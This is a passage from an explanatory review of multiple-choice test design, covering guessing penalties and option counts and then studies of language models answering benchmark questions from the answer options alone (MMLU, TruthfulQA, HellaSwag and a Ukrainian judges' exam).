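| Clue to the right answer from an eponymous term | 71.3% | 63.0% |
| Implausible distractors | 51.5% | 47.0% |
| Negative phrasing | 60.7% | 50.3% |
| Main idea in the options instead of the stem | 50.8% | 64.0% |

The first three rows fit the idea that students exploit cues. The researchers expected negative phrasing to make questions harder, but the result went in the opposite direction. The flawed and unflawed questions were also different questions, so some of the gaps may reflect subject matter. The results for option length (*p* = 0.047) and implausible distractors (*p* = 0.026) are fairly weak evidence, since ten comparisons will often produce at least one *p* value below 0.05 by chance.

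### Penalties for wrong answers

Examiners can try to discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and an error costs *c* points. A respondent who has probability *p* of being right can expect to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

by answering. This is more than zero, and so better than a blank, when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

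A blind guess among *k* options is correct with probability *p* = 1/*k*. It gains nothing on average when *c*/(1 + *c*) = 1/*k*, which gives a penalty of *c* = 1/(*k* − 1). This is the correction for guessing from the previous section, except that examinees are now told about it in advance.

| Cost of an error | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Blind guessing gains nothing with |
| --- | --- | --- |
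| Nothing | 0% | – |
| 1/4 point | 20% | 5 options |
| 1/3 point | 25% | 4 options |
| 1/2 point | 33% | 3 options |
| 1 point | 50% | 2 options |

A guess after elimination still pays. If a respondent correctly discards *r* of the *k* options and picks at random among the others, the expected gain under this penalty is

*r* / ((*k* − *r*)(*k* − 1))

Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, considers an examinee who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions but knows none of the answers. Guessing among the remaining three options gives five right and ten wrong answers on average. With a third of a point deducted for each wrong answer, the examinee gains 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. In the garden question, ruling out 8 and 10 metres makes a guess worth a third of a point on average.

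A full-point penalty would remove the expected gain from guessing at random between 4 and 5 metres. It would also deter a student who favours the right answer but is only 45% sure of it from answering, so the examiner would learn nothing about what that student knows.

### How examinees respond to penalties

For years, examiners who used the penalty told examinees not to guess if they were unsure. Frary credits the psychometrician Frederick Davis with pointing out in 1967 that people who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able people who obeyed it. Davis proposed telling examinees to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and most later instructions have followed his proposal.

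Many examinees still leave too many questions blank. Frary reports surveys in which some said, wrongly, that random guessing would lower their scores. When researchers asked examinees to answer the questions they had skipped, the examinees did better than chance, which suggests they had some knowledge they hadn't used.

On a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, the usual penalty for wrong answers can create a ten-point difference in expected score between two students with the same knowledge. Both know 50 answers, can rule out two options on another 30 questions and have no idea about the last 20. The first guesses on the 30 and expects 60 points, while the second leaves them blank and gets 50. Without a penalty, both would answer every question and expect 70.

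A timid student can also score higher than a confident one who has the same misconception. The confident student chooses the distractor and loses points, while the timid student leaves the question blank.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, used decision theory to analyse whether examinees should answer or leave a question blank when unsure. Under the standard penalty for wrong answers, an examinee who wants the highest expected score always does at least as well by answering. Following instructions not to guess therefore never raises that examinee's expected score and often lowers it. The analysis is harder for people who have other aims or who misjudge how likely they are to be right. For example, a candidate who only wants to pass and is one point short should take any guess that could earn a point, but should stop once they reach the pass mark. Budescu and Bar-Hillel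 doubt that any instructions can serve everyone, and recommend counting only right answers.

The way a scoring rule is described may also affect whether people guess. On a four-option test, an examiner can deduct a third of a point for each wrong answer, or give a quarter of a point for each blank and deduct nothing. Both rules rank the same set of answer sheets identically, because adding a third of a point per question to the first score and multiplying the total by three quarters gives the second. But losing a third of a point may feel worse than missing out on a quarter. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports three experiments in which participants considered hypothetical tests and stated how certain they would need to be before answering. Their answers supported the prediction that framing affects the tendency to guess.

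Researchers have also asked whether penalties put women at a disadvantage. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* reviews earlier work with mixed results. In eight years of data from one medical course, men did far better on tests where the only options were true, false and abstain, while women did better on short written answers. But a study of first-year university students found a male advantage when there was no penalty, and no significant difference once students also had to rate their confidence, which works somewhat like a penalty.

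One alternative lets students show partial knowledge by marking the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that, compared with ordinary penalties, this reduced the percentage of students who left any question blank by an average of 28.3% but didn't raise average grades.

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, thought that penalties for wrong answers could make scores more accurate. He called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible", outlined a different assumption under which the penalty was clearly superior, and called for studies to test it. By Frary's account, those studies did not consistently favour either method, and the differences were generally minimal. Frary suggests that few examinees may be totally ignorant of many questions, and that those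 who are may guess anyway.

More recent simulations support this. The Paris School of Economics paper *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* reports that the two methods estimate ability with similar error, because the penalty reduces the noise from guessing but leads test-takers to leave more questions blank. Either method would need about 30% more questions to be as accurate as the most efficient scoring rule.

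Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, go further and call the penalty irrational. They say the same of *key balancing*, in which examiners make each letter correct about equally often. Suppose a 20-question test has exactly five correct answers at each letter. A student who is sure of 17 answers and has used A, B and C five times each can work out that the other three are all D. If examiners instead choose each position at random, the answers a student already has don't help in guessing the rest.

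### Multiple choice compared with written answers

When multiple-choice tests began to spread, critics complained that scores were too high compared with those from short-answer tests. Penalties for wrong answers lowered the scores, but Frary warns against treating the result as an estimate of how examinees would have scored on a short-answer test. Guessing is only one reason multiple-choice scores are higher, because people can also recognise answers that they cannot produce. Someone who picks the correct spelling of a word from a list may still misspell it in dictation. No formula based on the number of options can predict how often this happens, so an examiner has to give both tests to find out.

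A test can inflate everyone's score and still rank people correctly. In *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?*, Lin and Singh (2016) compared multiple-choice and free-response versions of two physics questions, one about the friction on an object resting on a slope and the other about the force on a roller coaster cart as it crosses a hump. The wrong options came from research on students' common mistakes. In one course, 185 students answered the multiple-choice versions, and in a comparable course, 153 students wrote their own answers. In both formats, students who did better on the whole final examination also tended to do better on these questions.

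The distractors were well chosen. Of the written answers, 84% on the first question and 88% on the second matched one of the options. On a real multiple-choice examination, the remaining students would have discovered that they were wrong because their answer wasn't listed, and could then have checked their work or guessed.

Lin and Singh also converted each written answer to the option it matched, marked that option right or wrong, and compared the result with the mark from a detailed grading scheme. The correlation was high for the friction question but only 0.483 for the roller coaster question, where several distractors reflected different degrees of understanding. Giving partial credit for the better distractors raised that correlation to 0.945.

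These correlations leave out guessing because the students had never seen the options. They measure how much information an examiner loses by looking only at the final answer, not what students gain from seeing the key. Two questions are also a small basis for a general conclusion. Lin and Singh cite two earlier physics studies with broader comparisons. Hudson and Hudson found a good correlation between three multiple-choice examinations and 14 written problems, and Scott, Stelzer and Gladding found that multiple-choice scores ranked students much as their written explanations did.

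### How many options to offer

Adding options to each question lowers the chance rate, but the extra reading leaves time for fewer questions. The know-or-guess model can be used to estimate this trade-off roughly. Suppose examinees have time to read 120 options in total, and that reading the stems takes no time. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated share of questions a person knows.

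| Options per question | Questions that fit | Error if the person knows 20% | Error if the person knows 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 24 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

Three options work best for the weaker examinee and tie for best for the stronger one, though the differences are small. The best number of options rises with the length of the stem. If reading the stem takes as long as reading three options, four options are best for an examinee who knows half the answers. These results assume that the extra distractors are plausible, because an option that everyone rejects adds reading time without making the answer harder to guess.

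### The case for multiple choice, and where it assumes people

The best argument for multiple choice is that it makes better use of limited examination time. Choosing an answer is usually quicker than writing one, so an examiner can ask more questions and cover more of the subject. Suppose an hour allows 15 written questions or 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For a student who knows half the material, the standard error is 12.9 percentage points on the written test and 8.3 on the multiple-choice test, even after allowing for blind guesses. In this example, multiple choice is more precise as long as the hour allows more than five multiple-choice questions for every three written ones.

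Marking is also consistent. If the main purpose is to rank candidates, as in admissions, inflating everyone's score by a similar amount does little harm.

The consistency of marking does not depend on who is taking the test, but the argument about time does, because a language model doesn't tire and a developer can run many copies at once. An evaluation can therefore include thousands of written answers if there is a reliable way to mark them. Reading time also limits human examiners to three or four options per question, whereas reading more options takes a model little extra computation.

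The argument from ranking also depends on who takes the test, though less obviously. SAT examinees who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal scores, so guessing and ability affected the ranking in the same direction. Examiners have to check whether this holds for each new population. Language models differ in their training data and methods, and one may be much better than another at using the answer options while knowing no more about the subject.

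Penalties for wrong answers work as intended only if examinees have read the rules, want a high score and can judge their chance of being right. People often misjudge that chance. A model may not adjust its answers to an announced penalty at all unless it was trained to.

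## Experiments that hide the question

In the SAT experiments, examinees could read the questions but not the passage. Researchers who test language models usually hide the whole stem. For the garden question, the model would see only the four widths and an instruction to choose. The model's score under these conditions is its *choices-only accuracy*, which should be about the chance rate if the model needs the question to find the answer.

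Researchers can run the experiment in two ways. They can prompt an existing model with only the options, which measures what that model can already do without the stem. Or they can train a classifier on options labeled right or wrong and test it on new ones, which measures how much a program can learn about the differences between a benchmark's right and wrong options.

### Origins in language inference

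The design comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The answer depends on the premise, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it beat the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest of them, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the most common label. SNLI's makers had shown paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label, and the workers' choice of words revealed many of the labels. If 90 of the 100 hypotheses containing some word are false, a classifier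 that answers "false" whenever it sees the word will be right 90% of the time.

Poliak and colleagues thought some such successes showed a kind of language understanding, as when a program used knowledge of the world to reject a hypothesis, even if the task wasn't designed to test this. They were more worried about programs that had learned only the statistical patterns in how people wrote the data. Researchers still argue over the same distinction in multiple-choice tests.

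### Prompting a model with the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the method to prompted language models. They gave four openly available models only the answer options from three four-option benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly above the rate for always choosing the most common letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag was the only one of the three with correct answers from people and distractors from a model, so a difference in style may have revealed the correct answers.

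Balepur and colleagues then tested three possible explanations. One was that the models had memorised the benchmarks during training. To test this, they showed the question but made the options useless by leaving them blank, removing them, or printing the correct answer beside all four letters. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none did. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model that had memorised the wording of an answer but not its letter would fail this test and still pass the choices-only test.

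Another possibility was that some options look correct even without the others for comparison. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. If a model accepted the correct option and one distractor, it earned half a point, because it would have had to guess between them. If it rejected all four, it earned a quarter of a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they seem to have benefited from comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher when they saw one option at a time.

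The last explanation was that a model can work out the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This was about as accurate as the choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and nearly always more accurate than pairing the options with an unrelated question. They examined 50 ARC questions that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly in this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the model's invented question, and 42% of those 43 invented questions meant the same as the original. When the model chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. Guessing the question therefore explains some of the success but leaves much of it unexplained.

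### Training a classifier on the options

A model that is only prompted may miss cues it could learn to use with training. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise they split the test questions in half at random, trained on one half and tested on the other.

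The last column of this table applies the correction for guessing to their results.

| Benchmark | Chance rate | Score from options alone | After correction for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro, with neither question nor image | 10% | 51% | 46% |

With the questions hidden, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored lower on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, than on MMLU, but did better relative to chance. Many of MMLU's questions come from exams for people, whereas language models helped write SuperGPQA. The researchers suspect that right and wrong options are easier to tell apart when models write them. In support, they cite the classifier's 61% score on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model.

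They describe the classifier's score as a lower bound, because another classifier might find cues that this one missed. For a question with two options in random order, the argument can be made exact. The classifier has to decide whether it is looking at a right answer followed by a wrong one, or the reverse. Let *D* be the total variation distance between these two kinds of pair, a measure that is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible classifier is right with probability

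(1 + *D*) / 2

A classifier that scores 70% on new questions therefore shows that *D* is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error, but it sets no upper limit. A low choices-only score may only mean that nobody has found the cues yet. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the answer options, and 41% after training.

Chandak and colleagues also call the score a lower bound on the share of questions that can be solved without the stem. That claim is too strong unless the score is first corrected for guessing, because someone guessing at random gets a quarter of MMLU right without solving any of the questions.

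The score is also not a lower bound on what a model gains in an ordinary evaluation. The classifier was trained on hundreds or thousands of the benchmark's own answers, which a model taking the test is not supposed to have seen. The experiment also doesn't measure gains that require the stem, such as those from working backwards from the options.

### Do models use the cues when they can see the question?

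A respondent who could guess an answer may still work it out, as with the SAT passages. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, looked for the same behaviour in language inference. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on complete sentence pairs from two datasets. They then collected pairs whose label a simpler program could predict from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, and rewrote the rest of each example so that the correct label changed.

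In one pair, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the edited premise put her in the Sahara, which made it true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. Across 600 such examples, RoBERTa scored between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds of label change. It scored only 42% when the edit changed the hypothesis from undecided to true.

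Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success with part of the input suggests a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on complete inputs sometimes did rely on the partial cues, depending on the task and the data.

For multiple choice, *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) pairs questions that have the same two options but different correct answers. For example, two questions about the weather might both offer "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct each time. A model that ignores the questions and picks the same option both times gets one of each pair right, so it scores 50% however well it can guess from the options alone.

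They made 820 such questions from six common-sense datasets by searching for pairs of questions in which each one's correct answer was close in meaning to a distractor in the other. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the originals. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 when the prompt contained five examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. If there were no ties, these values mean that only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and three with ten.

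This is good evidence that none of the 12 models ranked where it did mainly because of the options, but it is weaker evidence about their scores. If cues in the original options had raised every model's score by ten points, all the scores would fall by about that much on the new questions and the ranking would not change.

Balepur and Rudinger also warn against subtracting a model's choices-only accuracy from its ordinary accuracy to estimate how many questions it can answer from the stem alone. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a four-option test from the stem alone and has a choices-only accuracy of 45%. If it is equally good at using the options on the questions it can't answer from the stem, it gets 45% of the other 40% right and scores 78%. But cues in the options may help it only on questions it could already answer from the stem. It would then get the chance rate of 25% on the rest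 and score 70%, the same as a model that finds no cues at all. Subtraction would give 33% in the first case and 25% in the second, when the right figure is 60% in both.

### Reasoning models without the question

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could make them better at exploiting the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models answered with and without the question stem, and with and without reasoning.

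When the models could see the stem, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper's results section gives this count, but its introduction gives 27). Without the stem, reasoning helped in 15. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

On SuperGPQA, three of the weaker models scored almost as well without the question stem as with it when they answered directly. Much of their ordinary scores may therefore come from the options. Reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that it helped them use the question.

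Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made it write much more but increased its choices-only accuracy only slightly. Longer reasoning also brought no significant gains when the models could see the question, so the small increase doesn't show that the options had no more clues to find.

The prompt told models to use any strategy necessary, which may have encouraged guessing. In a check on six models, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option usually lowered choices-only accuracy by a few points. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, for example, fell from 52.9% to 48.5% on ARC. A more ordinary prompt also lowered some scores, mainly because models declined to answer more often. All scores stayed well above 25%.

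Balepur and colleagues next studied how the models answered without seeing the question. One researcher read 180 examples of choices-only reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B on ARC questions, and sorted the strategies into five kinds. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the examples and agreed on 93% of the labels.

| Strategy | Example from the models' reasoning |
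| --- | --- |
| Recalling facts | Living things "need energy to survive", so that option is true |
| Eliminating options | Spiders eat insects, not grass, so that option is false |
| Finding patterns | Three of the four options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number in the list |

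In their view, only the last of these strategies avoids using the skills that the questions were meant to test. It was also the only strategy with a statistically significant link to failure on ARC (*p* = 0.002). No strategy had a significant link to failure on MMLU.

Trying to guess the question did not by itself make a model more likely to choose the right option, but guessing it correctly did. When a model guessed a question on ARC and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched 9% of the time. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

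In one case the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model's reasoning included two possible questions. The answer to "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" would be trees, and the answer to a question about metals would be aluminium. The model chose trees on the grounds that teachers ask about renewable resources more often. This guess takes some knowledge of both natural resources and school tests.

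The difference between 83% and 9% doesn't prove that the models found the question first and the answer second. A model that picks trees first and then looks for a reason will probably also write a question about renewable resources. The models may also have memorized the questions. None of the guessed questions repeated the original word for word, but a model could paraphrase a question from its training data.

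Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on whether the written reasoning was informative. Models mostly kept the same answer when asked to reason, and more than 90% of the time GPT-5 could identify the chosen option from the reasoning. In the third check, the researchers tampered with 42 questions, for instance by replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These results rule out reasoning unrelated to the answer. A model could still have made up a plausible explanation after choosing, and the researchers treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

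When the same three models could see the questions, their written output still showed them recalling facts, eliminating options and looking for patterns. They also used shallow cues, but usually to check an answer after solving the problem.

### A flaw in the test, or part of the knowledge?

Chandak and colleagues take the stricter view that any score above chance casts doubt on the test as a measure of answering questions, because a model that hasn't seen the question can't be answering it. Balepur and colleagues (2025) reply that choices-only accuracy is not enough to show that a test or a model is at fault, because a model can achieve it using the knowledge being tested.

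Some questions clearly support the second view. The stem "Which of these statements is true?" adds almost nothing to the options, so a respondent who identifies the one true statement without seeing the stem has done the whole task, not taken a shortcut.

Other questions support the first. Picking 1.5 because it looks messy shows no knowledge of the subject. A model that does this on a benchmark will gain nothing from the habit when a user asks for a number without giving four options.

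The oil and coal example is harder to classify. The model could identify the renewable resource and would very likely have answered the real question correctly, but the options revealed the topic and the possible answers. Whether the credit is fair depends on what the score is supposed to measure, as in the dispute over the SAT.

Inflation matters most on questions a model would get wrong without options. A model that can guess the hidden question from the options and answer it has shown a skill, but its score may not be inflated, since it would have answered correctly anyway. A high choices-only score is therefore a reason to examine the questions one by one.

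### Sorting the questions with BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that tries to do this sorting automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see the options, reason about them, choose one and guess the question. Another model then judges whether each guess means the same as the real question. The toolkit flags a question as having a shortcut if, by majority vote, the models find the answer but not the question.

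Suppose the hidden question is about recycling and the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only option related to drinks. If it then guesses that the question was about drinks, this counts towards a flag. It counts against a flag if the model picks the can as the only recyclable item and guesses the question accordingly.

GPT-5, the best of the 23 judges tested, agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 questions, with a kappa of 0.61. A judge that always answered "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%. Two people who labelled the same 50 questions agreed on 84%, so the task is somewhat unclear to people too, and GPT-5 agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other.

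On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly from the options on 83% of questions, but only 6% remained flagged after the filter removed the matching guesses. The toolkit flagged 31% of HellaSwag and 12% each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

Luck makes these percentages hard to compare. If three models guessed blindly and independently on a four-option question, at least two would be right with probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³

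or about 16%. They would rarely guess the question as well, so the toolkit would flag most of these lucky answers. The 12% for MMLU is therefore no higher than blind guessing could produce, though the real models were neither blind nor independent. With ten options the same calculation gives less than 3%, so luck can't explain most of the flags on MMLU-Pro. That fits the results from Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which also found more to exploit there than in MMLU.

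Balepur and colleagues then tested ten models on the full questions from 12 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 77% on both the flagged questions and the others, and removing the flagged ones did not change the models' ranking. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, the flagged questions should have been easier.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the toolkit leaves a question unflagged when models can guess it from the options, and such questions are probably familiar and easy. The flagged questions may be harder in other ways, which would hide some of the benefit of the shortcut. SuperGPQA was the only benchmark on which the models did better on flagged questions, by 53% to 47%.

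The 2025 paper on reasoning models gives an example of how to repair a question that has a shortcut. An ARC question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the odd one out became a wrong answer, the glass bottle, and the model chose it because the other three items all had to do with heating or preserving food.

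## Experiments that change the answer options

If the options give away answers, one remedy is to write better options. Benchmark makers have added options, reworded them, and removed questions that a program could answer from the options alone. If the changes work, a model given only the options should score at the chance rate.

### Adding options: MMLU-Pro

Going from four options to ten lowers the chance rate from 25% to 10% and leaves more distractors to eliminate. MMLU-Pro makes this change to MMLU, using additional wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. It also drops questions that most models answered correctly.

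The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. After correction for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%, so the right answer was easier to pick out, relative to chance, on MMLU-Pro. A respondent who knows half the answers on each test and does as well as the classifier on the rest would have an expected score of 69.5% on MMLU and 70.5% on MMLU-Pro, so MMLU-Pro's extra options would not lower the score. If the respondent guessed blindly on the rest instead, the extra options would lower the expected score from 62.5% to 55%.

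The added distractors may read differently from the original options. A classifier that recognised all six would only have to choose among the original four, and 39% accuracy on those would account for nearly all of the 41%. But the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions, so the match could be a coincidence.

Raman and colleagues prompted models with the options, without training them. On a scale corrected for guessing, nearly all the models without built-in reasoning did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though they still beat chance by 5 to 10%. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models also tended to do worse on MMLU-Pro, but they exploited it more than the other models exploited MMLU.

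The two results are compatible. More distractors make the questions harder for a model that relies on what it already knows, but the classifier had trained on thousands of the benchmark's questions and could learn how the wrong options were written. Ten options therefore make a test harder for a model that has never seen such questions, but perhaps not for one trained on questions made the same way.

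### Rewriting the options: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was originally designed for free-form answers, with several wordings of each popular falsehood so that graders could recognise it in different forms. Reusing these wordings as distractors revealed the correct answer, because the distractors repeated one another.

One question asks whether water can turn into wine. Three of the four options are "yes": one because of miracles, one because of Jesus, and one with no reason given. The fourth is "no". A respondent who sees only the options can rule out the first two, because if either were correct, the plain "yes" would be too, and only one answer can be right. Of the two that remain, "no" is the odd one out among the original four.

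Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden if it applied both tricks without error. When Turner and Kurzeja had Gemini 1.5 Pro make the judgements, the tree scored 66.6% on 256 questions, against a chance rate of 22.4%.

For the later two-option version, the benchmark's makers picked the wrong answers by hand and tried to make them match the right answers in format and length. They also compared models on the two versions. Nearly all models scored higher with two options, so the makers concluded that models had probably not been using the tricks.

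That comparison doesn't rule out that tricks helped models score well above the 22.4% chance rate on old-version questions they couldn't answer. With two options, a model has a 50% chance of guessing right on such questions, so a lower score on the old version shows only that any tricks worked less than half the time on them.

The new version did not remove the cues either. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on it, or 66% after correction for guessing.

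Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, identified some of the cues that reveal whether an answer is true. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how often it repeats words. A simple statistical model that used only these features, and was given one answer at a time, could tell true from false 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most. The study's web page, *judging by the cover*, reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

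As Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the honest reply to a question about a popular myth, so a truthful model should say it often. But a model that has learned to favour denials will fail whenever the surprising claim is true. To test for this, the researchers wrote 131 new questions in which the false answer was longer, hedged and began with a negation, while the true answer was a bare statement. The six-feature model got them all wrong. The researchers also trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a language model's internal representation of the text. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on the new questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

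### Removing questions that contain cues

Namjoo and colleagues then tried to clean the two-option version by deleting questions. Their program finds the question whose two answers differ most in the ways the six-feature model relies on, removes it and refits the model. It repeats this until the model can barely separate true answers from false ones, then restores any question that doesn't reverse this result. Of 790 questions, 476 remained, and the six-feature model's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

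After training on the cleaned questions, five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the 131 reversed questions, and none changed significantly on 131 ordinary questions. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B improved greatly, to 45.0%, but still did no better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers warn that a benchmark can still contain cues even if their six features score low. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, the six features separated right and wrong answers barely better than chance. Yet when Raman and colleagues gave reasoning models only PIQA's options, all but one scored above 80%. Presumably many of the wrong options describe something that wouldn't work for any purpose, which a model can detect without that showing up in a count of negations.

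HellaSwag had the opposite problem, because its distractors were often badly written. The benchmark asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, and an early language model wrote the wrong continuations. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 10,042 questions. It found nonsense in at least one distractor in 84.5% of the questions, but in the correct option in only 1.5%. When the researchers removed the short text, models on average chose the same option as before 68% of the time.

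Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a smaller set with fewer of these faults. Models that see only the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag, so the repair worked by that test. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

The cause of the increase isn't established, but removing questions in which another option is as good as the key could have contributed. Claude judged this to be true of 21.1% of HellaSwag questions. Removing such questions makes a test fairer, since a model no longer loses credit for a sensible answer. It also removes questions on which a classifier would have had to guess, so the right answer is easier to pick out in the rest.

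### Filtering against one model: the Ukrainian judges' examination

A benchmark maker who doesn't know what the cues are can still have a model answer each question without the stem and discard the ones it gets right. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether other models could still answer the remaining questions without the stem.

Ovcharov extracted 11,990 questions, each with four options and an official answer key, from a bank that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in July 2024 for candidates to the appeal courts. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The options are to exercise property rights in intellectual work, to dispose of a bank deposit, to perform "minor everyday transactions" and to perform "various everyday transactions". The third is correct and uses the civil code's wording, so someone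 who knows the code could recognise it without seeing the question.

Simple strategies did little better than chance. Always answering A scored 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, to check whether the correct ones were copied from statutes. Choosing an option only when the search found it and no others scored 12.8%, because the search usually found several or none.

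Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, did better. Ovcharov asked it every question eight times, with the options in a randomly drawn order each time, and it answered correctly 38.3% of the time. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain questions. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, when blind guessing would have produced about 0.2 such questions. It was wrong all eight times on 29.3% of questions, compared with 10% expected from guessing, so it must have consistently favored a wrong option on many questions.

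Ovcharov discarded questions that Haiku answered correctly at least five times out of eight, which a blind guesser would do only 2.7% of the time. The filter kept 8,128 questions, and Haiku scored 20.4% on them in their published order without the stem. This score was below chance because the filter had kept the questions on which Haiku preferred a distractor.

GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions without the stem. The filter had removed cues that Haiku could use but left many that a stronger model could use. Other models could also use the cues it removed. On a sample of 200 discarded questions, 11 of the 12 other models tested scored between 51.8% and 78.9%.

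In November 2026, Ovcharov tested more models and found the same failure in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49.3% on the kept questions. GPT-5.6 also failed under each of five wordings of the prompt, scoring between 46.3% and 52.4% on a sample of 400 kept questions.

Since the bank was public, the models may have seen it in training. Ovcharov tested for memorisation by hiding one distractor and asking the model to reproduce it, because a wrong answer invented by an examiner can't be worked out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. But neither model was better at choosing the key without the stem on those questions than on others, which is fair evidence against memorisation. The reported test did not include GPT-5.6.

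The cues can have added little to GPT-5.6's ordinary score, because it answered 95.8% of a sample of the kept questions correctly with the stem visible. They could add more to the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 32.0% without the stem and 74.0% with it. Recognising a phrase from the civil code takes legal knowledge, so part of the choices-only score reflects what the examination is supposed to test. Ovcharov had no scores from lawyers who saw only the options, which would have shown how much an expert can recognise.

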